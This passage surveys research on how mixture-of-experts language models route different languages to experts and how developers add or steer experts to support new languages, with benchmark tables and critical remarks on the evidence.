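Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran FLORES sentences in English and twelve other languages through four open models: OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. At each layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over a sentence's tokens. They then compared the result $P$ with the result $Q$ for the English version, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

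$$D(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. $D$ is zero when the router spreads both sentences over the experts in the same proportions. The researchers also corrected for routers becoming more selective in later layers.

Routing diverged more from English in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. The pattern was clearest in Qwen3. In OLMoE, it appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages, in which that model performs very poorly. Routing for Bambara, a West African language that all four models handle badly, diverged strongly from English at every layer.

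In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) counted how often the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B selected each expert on Belebele text, and found the same pattern. Languages from the same family or with similar scripts tended to use the same experts, as Russian did with Ukrainian and Chinese with Japanese. Chinese and Japanese are unrelated but share many characters, so similar scripts may be enough to make routing similar. Using the same language may also be enough, since Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing in the middle layers was similar whether Arabic was written in its own script or in Latin letters.

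Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, tried to separate the effects of shared tokens, language family and geographical distance on routing. They trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens, divided evenly among seven languages. In the final layer, routing was more similar between languages that shared more tokens (a rank correlation of −0.56 between overlap and divergence). The correlation was only 0.11 for family membership and 0.46 for geographical distance. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and use similar experts, while English and Dutch share 9% and use different ones, although both are Germanic.

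Token overlap in OLMoE may mostly measure shared script. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries and presumably contains few whole Hindi words. If the tokenizer splits Hindi and Marathi into the same small set of Devanagari fragments, a 90% overlap is weak evidence that the languages share many words.

Low-resource languages also differ in how many experts they use. Chen and colleagues called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text. English and Chinese had the most exclusive experts. The other well-resourced languages had very few, fewer than Bengali and Swahili. Chen and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages use the shared experts less, which may limit how much they benefit from what the model learns in other languages.

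The choice of languages may explain part of this difference. The main set of ten included French and Spanish, so an expert in Romance languages would count as shared. It included no close relative of Bengali, so an expert that also served Hindi or Assamese could count as exclusive to Bengali.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that the tokens of a non-English sentence tended to go to the same few experts, especially in the last layers and in the lowest-resource languages. They attribute this to training on mostly English text, where the balancing penalty spreads English over many experts and leaves few for everything else. Encoding could also contribute, because a sentence split into bytes repeats the same few tokens, which a router would probably send to the same experts.

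### Changing the routing

Languages with routing closer to English's had higher Belebele scores. In the middle layers, the correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 for OLMoE and from −0.40 to −0.60 for GPT-OSS. Having more training text in a language could cause both similar routing and higher accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that similar routing improves performance.

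#### Switching off a language's experts

Chen and colleagues tested the role of exclusive experts by preventing the router from selecting them. They did this separately in the early, middle and late layers of Qwen3, then gave the model 250 school mathematics problems in each language. The table gives the share of correct answers, followed by the share written in the right language.

| Language | Unchanged | Early experts off | Middle experts off | Late experts off |
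|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8% / 97.6% | 53.6% / 99.2% | 84.0% / 98.0% | 72.4% / 24.8% |
| Swahili | 54.8% / 90.8% | 6.8% / 95.6% | 48.0% / 88.8% | 20.4% / 85.6% |
| French | 86.4% / 88.0% | 87.2% / 89.6% | 86.4% / 88.4% | 88.0% / 3.6% |
| English | 92.8% / 98.8% | 92.0% / 99.2% | 92.0% / 99.6% | 94.4% / 98.8% |

Switching off the early experts for Bengali and Swahili made the model often misread problems in those languages. With the late French experts switched off, it still solved the French problems but almost never answered properly in French. The late experts therefore help to control the output language, as the late attention heads in Llama 3.1 help to control the script. Switching off another language's experts had little effect, so the damage does not come simply from having fewer experts.

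The middle-layer result is weaker evidence. Those layers contain few exclusive experts, so switching them off was likely to have only a small effect, whatever they do.

#### Steering towards better-served languages

Bandarkar and colleagues pushed the router towards experts that a model uses for a subject in English. They looked for experts that the router selected much more often on English mathematics than on general English text, and found between 9 and 22 per model in the middle layers. For mathematics problems in other languages, they raised those experts' scores by half a standard deviation or forced the router to select them. They did the same for medicine. They did not change the weights, tokens or training data.

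| Model | Mathematics, ten languages | Mathematics, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | Mathematics, English | Medicine, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% → 71.5% | 60.0% → 64.5% | 89.6% → 89.2% | 63.8% → 64.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.4% → 78.0% | 62.7% → 64.5% | 95.2% → 94.8% | 68.2% → 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% → 58.9% | 14.8% → 16.1% | 88.0% → 85.6% | 57.8% → 58.8% |

Mathematics scores rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and language and fell in five. Bandarkar and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant across languages.

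Steering provides better evidence than the correlations because it involves no further training, so the amount of training text cannot explain the change in scores. English scores did not rise, so steering doesn't simply make the models better at mathematics. Steering layers slightly outside the middle region lowered scores, which suggests that languages need separate routes in those layers.

The gains are small, though, closing between 5% and 13% of the gap in mathematics between English and the other languages. The researchers also tuned the method separately for each model, which could inflate gains of this size if they tuned it on the test problems.

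Chen and colleagues got similar gains with another version of steering. On a different set of mathematics problems, steering the middle layers of Qwen3 towards experts associated with English raised the average across six languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, and steering them towards experts associated with Chinese raised it to 81.5%. Most of the gain from English steering came from Swahili, which rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, while Bengali rose by only 0.8 points.

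They conclude that steering works best between related languages or languages with the same script. The results hardly support this. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, which suggests that the test had 125 problems and that a change of 0.8 is a single problem. German gained nothing from steering towards English, its close relative, and 0.8 from steering towards Chinese.

### Adding experts for new languages

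Developers can also build the separation between languages into a model. *Sparse upcycling* turns an ordinary model into an MoE model by copying each layer's feed-forward network several times. If the developer freezes the original networks and trains only the copies on new languages, the model keeps its old knowledge. The router then has to learn to send text in the old languages to the original networks.

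#### Teaching the router to keep old languages on old experts

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MoE-LPR*, applied this to Qwen1.5-1.8B, adding Greek, Hungarian and Turkish in two stages:

1. They made five copies of the feed-forward network in each layer. They trained the copies and the routers on eight billion tokens in each new language, with every original weight frozen. The router picked two of the six experts for each token.
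2. They trained only the routers on a small mixture of old and new languages. The old languages were English, Chinese and Spanish, with 50,000 documents each. Their text amounted to less than 1% of the first stage's tokens.

In the second stage, an extra loss pushed tokens from the old languages towards the frozen expert, which has probability $p_0(t)$ for token $t$:

$$L_{\text{LPR}} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{old languages}} \ln p_0(t)$$

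The table gives averages over five tests, including translation. All the trained models saw the same text.

| Method | Total weights | Three new languages | Three old languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.8 billion | 34.4 | 54.0 |
| All weights trained | 1.8 billion | 41.1 | 49.7 |
| Several adapters with a router (LoRAMoE) | 2.6 billion | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| MoE-LPR | 5.8 billion | 45.1 | 52.1 |

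MoE-LPR improved more in the new languages than ordinary further training did, and lost less than half as much in the old ones. About half of its gain in the new languages came from translation. Its reading comprehension accuracy in those languages rose only from 33.2% to 39.9%, where guessing would give 25%. MoE-LPR also had the advantage of being a larger model, using 2.6 billion weights per token instead of 1.8 billion.

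Freezing the old weights was not enough to protect the old languages. Before the second stage, their average score was 47.1, lower than after ordinary further training, because the router sent their tokens to the new experts. Retraining the router on the mixed text raised the average to 51.3, and the extra loss term added another 0.8 points. In French and Portuguese, which the second stage did not include, scores fell by 1.1 points with MoE-LPR and 3.9 with ordinary training. That is encouraging for languages left out of the replayed text, but French and Portuguese are close relatives of Spanish, and a language like Telugu might not get the same protection.

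The router always selects two experts, so an English token passes through a new expert as well as the frozen one. The layer's output matches the original's only if the frozen expert gets nearly all the weight. A frozen model with its adapter switched off gives a stronger guarantee that English output stays unchanged.

#### Fewer experts and a classifier

*Less, but Better* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes LayerMoE, a method that measures how similar the hidden states of different languages are at each layer and adds experts in inverse proportion to that similarity. Most of the new experts therefore go to the early and late layers. In the layers where the hidden states of old and new languages are most similar, LayerMoE also places a small classifier before the router. If the classifier labels a token as belonging to an old language, the layer runs only the frozen expert.

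They compared LayerMoE with their own run of MoE-LPR, using two billion tokens per language and four multiple-choice tests.

| New languages | Method | Added weights | New-language average | Old-language average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, Hungarian, Turkish | MoE-LPR | 4.0 billion | 28.9 → 34.5 | 46.5 → 45.4 |
| Greek, Hungarian, Turkish | LayerMoE | 1.6 billion | 28.9 → 34.7 | 46.5 → 45.8 |
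| Bengali, Hindi, Nepali | MoE-LPR | 4.0 billion | 27.4 → 29.8 | 46.5 → 45.7 |
| Bengali, Hindi, Nepali | LayerMoE | 1.6 billion | 27.4 → 29.9 | 46.5 → 46.1 |

The two methods' scores are too close to rank, but LayerMoE added 60% fewer weights. Without the classifier, scores on the old languages fell by a further 0.5 to 0.7 points.

A model expanded this way can learn more languages later. When Zhang and colleagues added the Indian languages after the European ones, with new experts for each group, the average for the European languages fell by less than 0.2 points.

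The Indian languages gained less than half as much as the European group. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed token budget, which gave the badly encoded languages less text, but they did not repeat the training with equal amounts of text. The small model also still scored close to chance in the Indian languages, so these tests may have missed some of what it learned.

An unfamiliar script may make new languages easier to keep separate from old ones. Performance on the old languages fell by 0.5 points when the Indian languages were added and by 0.7 when the European group was added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Hungarian and Turkish interfere more because they share Latin letters with English and Spanish. However, the difference is small, and the model trained on the Indian languages may have forgotten less because it learned less.

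#### A comparison at equal computing cost

The most informative comparison uses a larger chat model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali to its base version, using three billion tokens per language. They added three new experts to each layer beside the frozen one, bringing the model to 24.7 billion weights.

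The researchers made the expanded model follow instructions by subtracting the base model's weights from those of Qwen's chat model and adding the difference to the shared weights and to every expert. They call the result DeltaMoE. The table compares it with dense models, which have no experts. One of these was trained on twice as much text to match DeltaMoE's compute.

| Method | Weights used per token | Three new languages | Four original languages |
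|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.6 billion | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Dense model, chat difference added | 7.6 billion | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| The same with twice the text | 7.6 billion | 73.0 | 77.9 |
| Dense model, averaged with original chat model | 7.6 billion | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| DeltaMoE | 13.3 billion | 75.0 | 81.2 |

With the same training compute, DeltaMoE scored 2.0 points higher in the new languages and 3.2 points higher in English, Chinese, Spanish and French. Averaging the weights of two dense models preserved performance in the original languages as well as DeltaMoE did, but lost much of the gain in the new ones.

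More than half of DeltaMoE's gain came from translation out of English, where the score rose from 40.3 to 88.1. Its advantage over dense training was smaller on other tasks. In reading comprehension, it scored 82.2% in the new languages, compared with 81.4% for the dense model trained on twice as much text.

The averages also do not show that instruction following in the original languages fell from 77.3% to 73.5%. The method preserved the original languages less well with Llama 3.1 8B, where their average fell from 80.4 to 77.3, although the dense model trained on the same text fell further, to 74.4.

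DeltaMoE's routing resembles that of models trained on many languages from the start. It routed nearly all English tokens to the frozen expert. It routed Hungarian tokens to the frozen expert in the middle layers and to the new experts in the upper layers. A network trained without a language can evidently still do much of the middle-layer processing for that language.

#### Retraining a few existing experts

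If a model already has experts, a developer can retrain some of them instead of adding more. Khandelwal and colleagues adapted their seven-language version of OLMoE to six other languages, using about 300 million tokens for each. For Marathi, they retrained experts that the model used mainly for Hindi, all of them in the last two layers.

The average score on a grammar test across the six languages was 76.9% before further training. Training only the language-specific experts raised it to 78.7%, and also training five widely used experts in each of the two layers raised it to 83.6%. Training every weight raised it to 89.7%. In Marathi, training the language-specific experts alone lowered the score from 68.5% to 66.5%, while also training the widely used experts raised it to 73.7%.

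Retraining only a few experts takes little compute but misses much of the possible gain. It also works only if the model has already learned a related language with more training data. Khandelwal and colleagues found that full training weakened the model's ability in earlier languages when it continued beyond 800 million tokens, and that training only selected experts weakened it less.

### Detecting the language and choosing a model

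The simplest router is a program that detects the script or language of a message and sends the whole message to a suitable model. In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) tested one with two small models, one English and one multilingual, that sort customer messages into three departments. The test had 322 non-English messages in twelve languages.

The router sent 313 of the 322 messages to the multilingual model and nine, all labelled Turkish, to the English one. Both models classified all nine correctly, so the apparent routing errors did not reduce accuracy. Some may not have been errors, since Khan and K S found that two of the messages labelled Turkish were probably in English. All 75 messages in a separate English set went to the English model, so its behaviour in English did not change.

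The combined system was right 77.3% of the time, the same as the multilingual model alone and well above the English model's 61.2%. Its accuracy was only 56% in Hindi and 62% in Bengali, even though every message in those languages went to the intended model. Training the multilingual model on the task raised that model's overall accuracy to 96.6%. These figures are a rough guide to performance on real messages, because a language model wrote all the test messages and there were only about 27 per language.

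#### Related languages in one script

A program can easily detect Kannada or Odia from the script's Unicode range. Devanagari text could be Hindi, Marathi or Nepali, so the program has to look at the words, and short messages may not contain enough of them to identify the language. The test of LangMAP's language selection did not include language pairs this close.

#### Romanised and mixed text

Romanising a text removes the script as a clue to its language, and it is not always clear which model should receive the text. Khan and K S also tested 156 messages that mixed English with Spanish, romanised Hindi, or Arabic written in Latin letters and digits.

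| Type of message | English model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English | 74% | 79% |
| Spanish and English | 94% | 87% |
| Arabic and English | 88% | 73% |
| All 156 messages | 84.6% | 79.5% |

The overall difference is not statistically significant, and it gives no reason to send messages that mix English with another language to the multilingual model. Many of these messages probably contained English words that revealed the right department. After training on the task, the English model scored 96.2% on mixed messages but 73.6% on the twelve languages in their usual scripts, so success on mixed text does not show that a model understands the other language.

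An MoE model can choose different experts for the English and Hindi words in a sentence, while attention still connects those words. In principle, this is an advantage over a detector that picks one model per message. However, apart from translation, MoE-LPR, LayerMoE and DeltaMoE were all tested on benchmarks in one language at a time, so it is unknown whether their routers can handle a sentence that switches between old and new languages.
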